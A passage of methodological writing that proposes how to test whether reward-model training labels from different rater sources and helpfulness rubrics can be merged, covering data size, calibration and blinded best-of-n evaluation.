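The researcher should also vary the amount of data. Merging may help with 1,000 expert ratings and hurt with 20,000, because more data reduces noise but not bias. Besides measuring accuracy on pairs, the researcher should check whether the predicted probabilities match how often raters make each choice. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) points out that accuracy doesn't reflect how strongly raters prefer one answer.

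If the two groups of raters interpreted their instructions differently, this design still could not separate the effect of the rubric from that of the raters. A crowd and an LLM judge could instead each rate the same answers under both HelpSteer2's and UltraFeedback's definitions of helpfulness, giving four sets of helpfulness ratings. If heads trained on the same rubric predicted each other's ratings well across sources, developers could merge labels by rubric. If heads trained on the same source predicted each other's ratings better across rubrics, developers should keep the sources separate, even when the rubric is the same.

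Finally, each version of the reward model should choose the best of several new answers, because predicting ratings isn't its purpose. Experts who don't know which version made which choice should compare the results. For factual questions, someone should also check the chosen answers against reliable references, because a merged head could match both sources' ratings and still reward errors that both miss.
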